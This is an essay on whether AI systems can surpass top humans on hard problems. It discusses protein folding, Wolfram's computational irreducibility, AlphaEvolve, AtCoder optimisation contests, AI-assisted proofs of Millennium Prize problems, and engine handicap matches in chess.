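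Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 exploited this subset. Its designers trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. For each new protein, it also takes in the sequences of related proteins from other species, which contain clues about the shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a compensating mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other, so positions that change together across species are probably close in space. The network combines these clues with the patterns it has learned to produce atomic coordinates, then refines them in a few further passes. It never searches through the possible shapes for the one with the lowest energy.

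In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a blind test in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Its median error along the protein's backbone was about one ångström, which is less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best team. This was a demanding comparison, because the other teams were specialists with their own software and weeks to work. AlphaFold did not make the NP-hard problem any easier, but most biologists had never needed to solve it.

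Wolfram is less impressed, and suspects that neural networks do well at protein folding partly because people judge the results by human standards, such as whether the general shape looks right. That may explain some of the enthusiasm, but CASP measures distances between atoms, and an error of one ångström is small by any standard. His stronger evidence is a comparison of predictions with experiments, which agreed well for proteins with simple structures but often much less well for complicated ones. He also doubts that the network would work on random chains, which have never been through natural selection.

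Much remained unsolved in 2025 and 2026. The assessors of the 2024 CASP round reported in 2025 that predicting the structure of single compact units of protein was largely a solved problem, but that antibodies bound to their targets, and RNA molecules with no known relatives, were still difficult. AlphaFold usually outputs one static shape, although many proteins switch between shapes and some have long stretches with no fixed shape. It gives little information about how a chain folds, and it does not reliably predict the effects of a single mutation. Peter Škrinjar and colleagues found in 2025 that AlphaFold 3 and similar systems became much less accurate at placing drug-like molecules on proteins as the cases grew less like their training data. In February 2026 DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs reported that a new system had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hard cases,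 but it has not released the system, so outsiders can't check the claim.

This pattern fits the narrow-region view fairly well, since the machine's lead is greatest where laboratories had already collected a lot of data. But the region contains most of the proteins that biologists study, and nobody could have predicted from the NP-hardness proof that it would be so large.

### Computational irreducibility and its pockets

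Wolfram has probably made the most explicit theoretical case for the narrow-region view, though he doesn't use the term. He calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its outcome with much less work than going through all its steps. His favourite examples are *cellular automata*, such as a row of black and white cells in which a fixed rule repeatedly sets each cell's colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours.

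Under one such rule, number 90 in Wolfram's catalogue, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Finding the colour of one cell after 1,024 steps takes about half a million updates if every step is simulated. A shortcut gives the same answer from only two starting cells, those 1,024 places to the left and right. The cell will be black if exactly one of them was black, so rule 90 is reducible. Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. A cell becomes black if exactly one of two conditions holds: its left neighbour is black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is black. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for rule 30 or proved that none exists.

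Wolfram believes that rule 30 is typical of systems that look complex. On the website of his book *A New Kind of Science*, he describes one class of complex-looking systems that are reducible, but says he strongly suspects that such systems are very rare. He argues that brains and AI systems are also computations, no more sophisticated than the processes they try to predict, so they can't systematically predict those processes faster than they run. In his view, science still works because every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, aspects of its behaviour that can be predicted with limited effort. AI may find new pockets, and Wolfram thinks it has found some in proteins. But he expects behaviour outside the pockets to keep producing surprises, and he answers the title question of his essay "Can AI Solve Science?" with a firm no.

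Wolfram trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, then asked it to continue new patterns for 64 steps. It was usually right where the behaviour was simple and only vaguely right where it was complicated. This is weak evidence that no shortcut exists, because the network was tiny and may have missed one. Wolfram notes that its errors sometimes dropped suddenly during training, and that he can't rule out more such drops.

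Wolfram's principle that the predictor is never more sophisticated than the system is also a conjecture, and even if it is true, two large questions remain. The first is how much of what people care about lies inside the pockets. Even infinitely many pockets could cover only a small share of it, just as infinitely many whole numbers end in six zeros but only one in a million does. The second is how many of the pockets people have already found. Wolfram concedes that nobody knows at the outset how significant the pockets will be or how well neural networks will find them. He also gives a reason to expect machines to find some that people can't, which is that human brains learn from sights and sounds, whereas a network can learn directly from chemical reactions or financial transactions. The number and size of the pockets is therefore an empirical matter, and protein folding is one data point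 that is fairly encouraging for machines.

Computers also have an advantage over people when a process is irreducible. If the only way to learn what rule 30 does after a million steps is to run it, a computer can run every step, while a person working by hand would complete only a small fraction of them.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, applies a loop like the chemist's to computer programs. A language model writes altered versions of some of the best programs found so far. An automatic evaluator, which the user normally supplies, runs and scores each new program. The high scorers become the starting point for the next round. The model doesn't have to be retrained between rounds, because its instructions include earlier programs and their scores.

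*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) uses a puzzle to explain why it can help to search among programs. The puzzle is to join 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. There are 2^1225 ways to draw the lines. A computer that adds and removes lines one at a time tends to end up with an irregular design that no single change improves. The best design, called the Hoffman–Singleton graph, is highly regular, and a short program can generate it. Searching among short programs therefore favours regular designs over the far more numerous irregular ones.

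In most of the experiments, the evolving programs were search methods. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to the language model could therefore lead to millions of quick trials.

AlphaEvolve's first large test was matrix multiplication, where the aim is to multiply two grids of numbers using as few multiplications of individual numbers as possible. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it matched the best known result for 38 of 54 grid sizes, improved on it for 14, and fell short on the other two. Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, then tried it on 67 problems from several branches of mathematics. It matched the best known results on most and improved on several, but did worse than people had on some.

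"Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale" says that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of AlphaEvolve's improvements. It puts more weight on the range of problems covered. Setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average, so a handful of people could work through dozens of problems in which none of them specialised. The paper also reports that AlphaEvolve works best when the score rises smoothly as the mathematical object being constructed improves, and that it sometimes struggles otherwise.

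Georgiev and colleagues also tested how well extra attempts can make up for a weaker model. On an easy problem, a cheap language model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost 15 to 30 times as much per unit of text, so it was cheaper overall. It beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Sometimes a mixture of models beat the expensive one alone, possibly because the weaker model added variety. These results suggest that intelligence and computing power can partly replace each other, but apparently less as problems get harder.

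### Optimisation contests against human experts

AlphaEvolve competes with published records, which may reflect years of work or one afternoon. Contests give people and machines the same problem and the same deadline. The Japanese company AtCoder runs *heuristic contests*, where the task is to write a program that finds the best solution it can to a problem too large to solve exactly, such as routing or scheduling. Three contests in twelve months or so show how quickly the comparison has changed:

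| Contest | Time allowed | Best human | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| World final, July 2025 | 10 hours | 1.81 trillion points (first) | 1.65 trillion points (second) |
| AHC058, December 2025 | 4 hours | behind the AI system | first, ahead of 804 people |
| World final, 2026 | 2 days | about a seventh of the AI system's score | about 50 billion points (first) |

In the 2025 AtCoder Heuristics World Finals, 12 of the world's best contestants competed against a model from OpenAI, which also sponsored the event. PC Gamer's *Humanity has prevailed (for now!)* (2025) reports that everyone had identical hardware and had to wait five minutes between submissions. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* notes that the model worked without human help for the full ten hours. It led for most of that time, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak,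 known as Psyho, overtook it near the end. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reports that he won by about 9.5%.

Five months later, an agent built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI won a shorter public contest with $1,300 worth of computing. The contestants had to plan production in a factory where machines make other machines. CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) reports that the agent won with a method the organisers had not expected, which valued machines that were not yet running as if they already were. The agent also rebuilt large parts of the plan at once, to escape from plans that no small change could improve. Aaronson asks whether there are many good heuristics that people haven't found, and the agent found one in an afternoon. But one contest is a small sample, and CNews adds that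 the same agent had finished between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests and that its overall rating was equivalent to 66th place among active contestants.

The 2026 final was much less close. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), contestants had two days to work on one problem, with no submissions overnight. The final ranking used new test cases, so nobody could win by tuning a program to cases they had already seen. The Korean data journalist 안 explains in *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?* that contestants placed mirrors, beam splitters and absorbing blocks on a 20 by 20 grid to produce 100 randomly chosen brightness levels, one after another. They could change the parts only 200 times in total, so they couldn't rebuild the layout for each level and needed one that could produce many levels with few changes. A human contestant briefly took the lead on the second day, but OpenAI's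 system finished near the maximum of 50 billion points, about seven times the best human score.

Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers chose a problem meant to suit people. Psyho guessed, in comments to the newsletter, that people would need at least a few more days to match the system's score. That extra time is probably a better measure of the lead than the factor of seven, because contest points may not be proportional to the quality of a solution. The system was far ahead of any one expert with two days, but a team of experts with two weeks might have matched or beaten it.

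We don't know how much computing power OpenAI used. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that, according to an OpenAI researcher, the system had no internet access and consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small program that let it use more computation on a problem. The same event had a separate division for problems with exact answers. The system solved all five, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved, although one of those two took it nearly six hours and several wrong attempts.

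These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI and humans share a limit at the level of the best individual humans, at least for two-day optimisation problems. They fit easily with the narrow-region view, because contest programs, like AlphaEvolve's, get a numerical score almost at once, and most jobs offer no similar feedback.

### What small improvements over human records show

Many of AlphaEvolve's improvements are tiny. Either people were already close to the best possible answer, or people and machines are both stuck far from it. We can't tell which from the size of the improvement. We need a proven limit on how good any answer could be, like the one that leaves almost no room to improve on the 2007 world tour.

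For three of AlphaEvolve's best-known results, mathematicians had proved limits of this kind, but much looser ones:

| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most equal balls that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | at most 868 |
| Fewest multiplications for two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers | 49 | 48 | at least 34 |
| Lowest possible peak for the sum of two random numbers | 1.5098 | 1.5032 | at least 1.28 |

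The record of 49 multiplications, for methods that also extend to larger grids, dates from 1969. The last problem is to choose a probability distribution on an interval half a unit long, from which two numbers are drawn independently and added. The aim is to make the peak of the sum's probability density as low as possible. If every number in the interval is equally likely, the peak is 2.

AlphaEvolve improved these records by 0.2%, 2% and 0.4%. The limits would allow a further 46%, 29% and 15%. But a wide gap can mean either that the constructions are poor or that the proofs are weak. In four dimensions, mathematicians had long known how to make 24 balls touch a central one and had proved that 26 was impossible. In 2003, Oleg Musin ruled out 25, which showed that the known construction was already the best possible.

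On another problem, the construction limited progress. The problem is to find how much larger the set of differences between two collections of whole numbers can be than the set of their sums, as measured by an exponent. The record had been 1.14465 since 2007. AlphaEvolve raised it to 1.1584 in May 2025. Later that month, Robert Gerbicz published a construction that reached 1.17305, a larger improvement than AlphaEvolve's.

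## Mathematical proof as a search problem

In Gwern's version of the hardness argument, theorem proving is one of the tasks too hard for any agent to get far ahead of others. In 2026, AI systems proved several theorems that mathematicians had wanted proved for decades, so mathematics is now one of the best tests of the argument.

### Gödel's letter

On 20 March 1956, the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann and asked what was in effect the P versus NP question, 15 years before anybody stated it formally. He imagined a machine that receives a mathematical statement and a number n, and works out whether the statement has a proof n symbols long. He wrote φ(n) for the number of steps the machine needs in the worst case, and asked how fast φ(n) must grow for the best possible machine.

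If the machine tries every string of symbols, φ(n) grows exponentially. With 50 symbols, there are about 10^1,699 strings of length 1,000. But Gödel wrote that if φ(n) grew only like n or n², machines could take over all of a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. The mathematician would pick an n so large that, if the machine found no proof, further thought about the problem would be pointless. Gödel considered such slow growth quite possible.

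Gödel's problem is in NP because proofs are easy to check. Each line of a formal proof must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer can check the lines one at a time. In the 1990s Samuel Buss proved that the problem is NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, the machine Gödel hoped for can't exist.

The limit on length matters too, because some short theorems have only extremely long proofs. This follows from the fact, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936, that no program can determine for every statement whether it has a proof of any length. If every provable statement of n symbols had a proof of at most 2^(2^n) symbols, for example, a program could determine whether any statement has a proof by trying all the strings up to that length.

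Mathematicians have always managed despite such limits by working on a tiny, unrepresentative selection of statements. We want to know how much better a machine can do on that selection.

### Why cheap checking helps a machine

Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of proving a theorem each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. In 300 attempts, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one correct proof. It would hardly be worth a mathematician's time to read 300 long manuscripts in search of a correct one, but if a program can check them overnight, she only needs to look at any that pass. The same program can also grade the system's proofs during training, without a human teacher.

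However, the program gives little guidance during the search. It rejects a proof with one false step just as it rejects a page of nonsense, whereas AlphaEvolve's constructions got scores that showed which ones were closer to the goal. Mathematicians and AI systems partly overcome this by splitting a theorem into smaller claims and checking each one separately.

Most people who check proofs by computer use Lean, a programming language for writing formal proofs. Lean confirms that a statement follows from the axioms, but reviewers have to check for themselves that it is the statement mathematicians care about. They also have to make sure that the file contains no unfinished steps or extra assumptions, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out.

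### Solved problems and open problems

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level math problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it with 50 problems in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5%. Epoch published a corrected set of 43 problems in June 2026, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set. It then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

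Somebody already knew the answer to every one of these problems, or Epoch could not have marked them. A system with a perfect score may well be better than any one mathematician, because few people could solve research-level problems in so many fields. But the score can't show that the system would solve a problem nobody has solved. It also can't distinguish between two systems that both get everything right, even if one is much better than the other.

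Open problems don't have this ceiling. Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős set contains 68 of them and allows a system $300 or 72 hours for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and all reported attempts together have solved five. The drop from 97.6% is partly a selection effect, because problems that people could solve easily would no longer be open. The budget is also small compared with those in later work.

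The label "open" can also be misleading. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

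One way to avoid this is to use problems whose solutions exist but are still private. The organisers of First Proof set ten such problems in early 2026, and OpenAI says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it attempted all of them. Scientific American described the results across AI systems as lukewarm, although one mathematician told the magazine that his colleagues were in shock over them.

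By May the evidence was much stronger. Erdős had conjectured that among n points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only barely faster than n. An unreleased, general-purpose OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed this limit by a fixed power of n, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI had been trying the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, not on this one in particular.

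### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density with velocity u, pressure p, viscosity ν and outside force f, they are (in suitable units)

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, and ∇·u = 0.

The first equation applies Newton's second law to a small piece of fluid, which accelerates because of pressure, friction and the outside force. The second means that the fluid can't be compressed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time, as one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. Under the official wording, a solution can prove either that breakdown never happens without an outside force or that it can happen with a smooth outside force.

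On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of the second kind, so the result does not cover the unforced case. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked together and found a proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the central idea to two people, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba, who combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows, or "layers", into a flow that breaks down. But the outside force stopped being smooth when they combined the layers. OpenAI's agents found a way to keep it smooth. So did Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used AI models to prove a related result for fluids without viscosity. Charles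 Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

Few mathematicians doubt the result, but they have learned little from it so far. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). In October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the 166-page paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. If he is right, the theorem is proved, but the Lean check doesn't verify the argument that people have been trying to read.

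### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same model, in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

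Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which a system can sometimes find by testing many candidates, whereas a general proof has to cover every case. 42% had a complete Lean certificate, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

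One of the most ambitious manuscripts claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture. If the proof holds up, it is itself a hardness theorem. Assuming P ≠ NP, it would imply that no polynomial-time method can give a better guarantee than a standard method already does for a wide class of problems in which the aim is to satisfy as many constraints as possible. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* stressed in October that mathematicians had not confirmed this or the other famous claims.

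OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, and soon revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports a wide range of reactions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, some possibly serious, and worries most about the proofs that nobody has put into Lean. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release more important than the Navier–Stokes proof.

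A proof can now be useful to mathematicians before it has been confirmed as correct. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the *Financial Times* that one of the October proofs, of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, had let him avoid several technical difficulties in his own work. But he didn't know whether anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), and it had not been independently checked.

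### Yang–Mills theory and the Riemann hypothesis

Two more Millennium problems followed in the autumn, one of them only in part. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. On 10 November five outside physicists who had checked the Lean version, about a million lines long, said they were satisfied that it matched the problem. They do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. The other half of the problem, which concerns a "mass gap" in the energies the theory allows, is still unsolved.

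Then on 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. Reading one line a second without sleeping would take more than six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, took a day to check the proof with several independent programs. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" in it.

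This is much better evidence than OpenAI had for most of its October manuscripts, because the checkers also confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Their certificate covers only the classical hypothesis, though Alpöge says the method also proves a more general one. One of the October manuscripts claimed that a certain function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis rules out zeros with real part above 1/2, so that claim is true whether or not the manuscript's own proof is right.

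In December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI, and he said that nobody fully understands it yet.

### Neglected problems or hard ones?

A supporter of the narrow-region view could say that machines have been solving problems for which the tools already existed but too few people had used them. Yang–Mills fits this description best. The proof builds on work Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, said in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that Balaban's programme had no obvious insurmountable obstacles but was very complicated, and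 that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s.

Some of the October results fit even better. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not respond when asked about this. If it did pose them, mathematicians had not spent years trying and failing to answer those questions. In August, OpenAI published ten results on problems that it said had seen no progress for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation, and OpenAI corrected its wording.

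Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis are much harder to describe as neglected. Even so, Martin Hairer of EPFL told NPR that everyone expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved. Generations of leading mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that many experts had spent little time on it directly because they saw no clear way to approach it.

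Alpöge started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times, Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He admits he is not yet expert in Claude's parts of the argument. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the proof largely a victory of human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built.

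That is fair as a matter of credit, but it is weak evidence about the gap between people and machines, because human mathematicians also build on earlier work. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem after Gerhard Frey and Kenneth Ribet had connected it to another conjecture, and nobody concludes from this that the theorem was easy. Human mathematicians could also have used Stepanov's method at any time in the previous 57 years.

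Witten's remark about ten Balabans suggests that the AI system needed no idea beyond the reach of people. But there was only one Balaban, and a machine that can do the work of the other nine in weeks is well ahead of any team that actually existed. In mathematics, the shared-limit view therefore looks weak when AI is compared with actual people, but whether it holds against an imaginary team with unlimited time is still open.

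A problem with no known approach would be a better test of originality. Witten suggests the mass gap, for which he sees no equivalent of Balaban's work to start from. He guesses, "at the risk of possibly sounding foolish", that a solution is pretty far off. If an AI system solved it soon without a new human idea, it would be hard to keep claiming that machines only finish work people have started.

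### Attempts, money and human selection

Somebody who reads only the published proofs sees a system that always succeeds. The number of failures behind them varies a great deal:

| Effort | Problems tried | Reported successes | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra on the Erdős set | 68 | 2 | at most $300 a problem |
| OpenAI's ten results, August 2026 | not given | 10 | under $2,000 each |
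| OpenAI's Millennium effort, September 2026 | all six open Millennium problems and a few others | Navier–Stokes and a related fluid problem | several million dollars |
| OpenAI's manuscripts, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372 groups, some only partial | very roughly $100 to $1,000 a group |

The programmer Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI's August figures did not include how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without reaching a solution. The total for October is public and gives a success rate of about 9%. If each failure used as much computing as each success, the real cost of a published group was nearly 11 times the figure in the table, or roughly $1,000 to $11,000. That would still be far less than one mathematician's annual salary.

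Even the 9% is hard to interpret. It may understate the model's ability, since OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, or overstate it, since some results are partial and others may turn out to be wrong. Leech and colleagues note that the success rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement was 45%. Such rates presumably depend as much on who chose the problems, and how, as on the model.

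A system's failed attempts at proofs matter less for judging whether machines can exceed people than for predicting how well it would do on the next problem. A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be just as correct after a million failed attempts, and human mathematicians don't publish most of their failures either.

People also made some of the choices. OpenAI started its Millennium effort because of rumours that someone had solved two of the problems. When the agents unexpectedly solved the related fluid problem, staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the new solution and passed the best ideas between groups. About 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens (word fragments) that the agents produced came from work on Navier–Stokes. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI concentrated on the version with an outside force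 only after hearing about his work. OpenAI says that neither its staff nor its agents saw that work before its release, and that it assigned every version of the problem to at least one group of agents.

A rumour that a problem is nearly solved is valuable because it shows where to search. Terence Tao, quoted by Willison, warned that even a rumour can now set off a massive AI effort, and that mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas as a result. An AI system choosing its own problems without such hints might do much worse. The October results are better evidence of how AI performs without them, because a single agent produced most of the results from a single prompt, though somebody or something still had to choose the 4,000 problems.

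Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Specialists could then sort the roughly 3,600 failures by how much effort people had put into each problem and whether a plausible method existed. If the model failed mainly on problems for which people had no plausible method, that would considerably support the narrow-region view.

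## How far top humans are from best play in chess and Go

Chess and Go allow at least a rough estimate of how far the best humans are from best play. Every position has a definite best result, millions of people have tried hard to play well, and machines have been better than all of them for years. We can't make the same estimate for mathematics, because nobody knows how good it is possible to be at it.

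Both games are also hard in the technical sense, which concerns versions played on boards of any size rather than a single size such as 8 by 8. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that no polynomial-time method can play this generalised chess perfectly, and J. M. Robson proved the same for Go under Japanese rules in 1983. These results hold whether or not P = NP, unlike those that rest on NP-hardness. Even the ordinary games are far too big to search in full, with more than 10^44 legal positions in chess and about 2 × 10^170 in Go.

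The shared-limit view, that hardness keeps machines close to the best humans, is wrong about chess and Go, where we would expect it to hold if it were true. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, in 2016, and the programs have improved a great deal since. It is less obvious how large the gap is, or how much better than the machines it is possible to play.

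### What a rating measures

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score per game is

E_A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of Komodo, probably the top program in 2016. Komodo's lead is 476 points. 10^(−476/400) is about 0.065, so Komodo's expected score is 1 ÷ 1.065, or 0.94. It should take about 94 points from 100 games, and it would lose a match of several games much more rarely than a single game. This is a rough figure because engines get their ratings mainly from playing other engines.

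A rating compares players with one another, so it doesn't measure how far any of them is from perfect play. Suppose a game has 40 rounds, each player earns up to 100 points a round for the quality of her move, and the higher total wins. One player averages 51 points a round and her opponent averages 50. If each round's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the first player wins about 99% of games, because her lead grows to 40 points on average while most of the luck cancels out. Two much stronger players who average 96 and 95 would have the same win rate, even though the winner is only 4 points a round short of perfection instead of 49.

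So Komodo's 94% is compatible with Carlsen playing either almost perfectly or terribly. To tell which is closer to the truth, we need to measure mistakes.

### Endgame tables and average loss

When few pieces remain on a chessboard, a computer can find perfect play by working backwards from checkmate. It marks every checkmate position, then every position from which a player can force one of those, and so on. By 2012 programmers had done this for all positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

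Ken Thompson of Bell Labs made one of the first such tables in the 1970s, for the four-piece ending of king and queen against king and rook. Textbooks regarded this as a fairly routine win for the queen. Walter Browne, one of the strongest American grandmasters, bet that he could beat the table from a position where perfect play wins in 31 moves. He failed to win within the 50 moves the rules allow. After studying the ending for two and a half weeks, he tried again and captured the rook on the 50th move.

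For complete games, analysts usually calculate *average loss per move*. A strong engine evaluates the position after the player's move and after the best move it can find, and the loss is the difference between the two evaluations, in pawns. This method covers every stage of the game, but it measures distance from the engine's play, which is imperfect. It also gives better scores to players who aim for quiet positions, where good moves are easy to find.

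### Giving a knight to a grandmaster

In *Rybka vs Meyer*, Larry Kaufman explains that in the mid-1800s, before chess had ratings, people classified players by the handicap they needed against the best. Kaufman is a grandmaster who has worked on several chess engines and organised many of the modern handicap matches.

Hardly anybody doubts that a chess player with an extra knight can force a win from the starting position, although nobody has proved it. If she can, any game she fails to win must contain at least one mistake that threw the win away, which can't be inferred from the result of an ordinary game.

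In 2008 the engine Rybka tried giving a knight to John Meyer, a master well below grandmaster strength, and lost all four games. Most of the recent matches involve Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself:

| Date | Leela played without | Opponent | Opponent's clock | Score (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | a knight | David Navara | mostly a few minutes | 3–7 |
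| Autumn 2024 | a knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | a knight | Awonder Liang | mostly a few minutes | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | a knight | Joel Benjamin | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 3.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | a knight | Fabiano Caruana | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 8.5–0.5 |
| Mid-2025 | a rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
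| November 2025 | a rook | 17 strong players | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
| March 2026 | its queen (the opponent gave up a knight) | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 14–20 |

Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the difference between their results to a new neural network that the developers had trained specially for handicap games. Lenderman also played against a specialised network, in an unofficial match that Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) calls a milestone.

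Thinking time makes a large difference to how well a strong human scores against a chess engine. Before his match against Leela, Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old former US champion, played practice games against it with an extra knight and ten minutes on the clock. He won one, drew 14 and lost 62, scoring about 10% of the points (Kaufman 2024, in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*). In the match, with an hour on the clock, he scored 56%, with two wins, five draws and one loss (quoted in Blass 2025, same thread). Leela was using only a second or two per move, and could be playing up to a dozen games at once.

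Benjamin won the match, but if the extra knight wins by force, he gave up a winning position in six of the eight games, with more than an hour to think in each.

Results were similar for somewhat weaker players at the November 2025 event. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the players who received a rook ranged from good club players to an international master and won only 5 of 31 games. Nobody won with an accuracy below 97%, according to the analysis tool on the chess site Lichess, and some players lost with 90–92%. Kaufman, who wrote the report, estimates that to play Leela evenly in slow games, a player with an extra rook would need a rating of about 2400, and a player with an extra knight about 2600. These estimates rest on few games, and many of the players were teenagers whose ratings were probably below their actual strength.

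### Scott Alexander's 2.4 pawns

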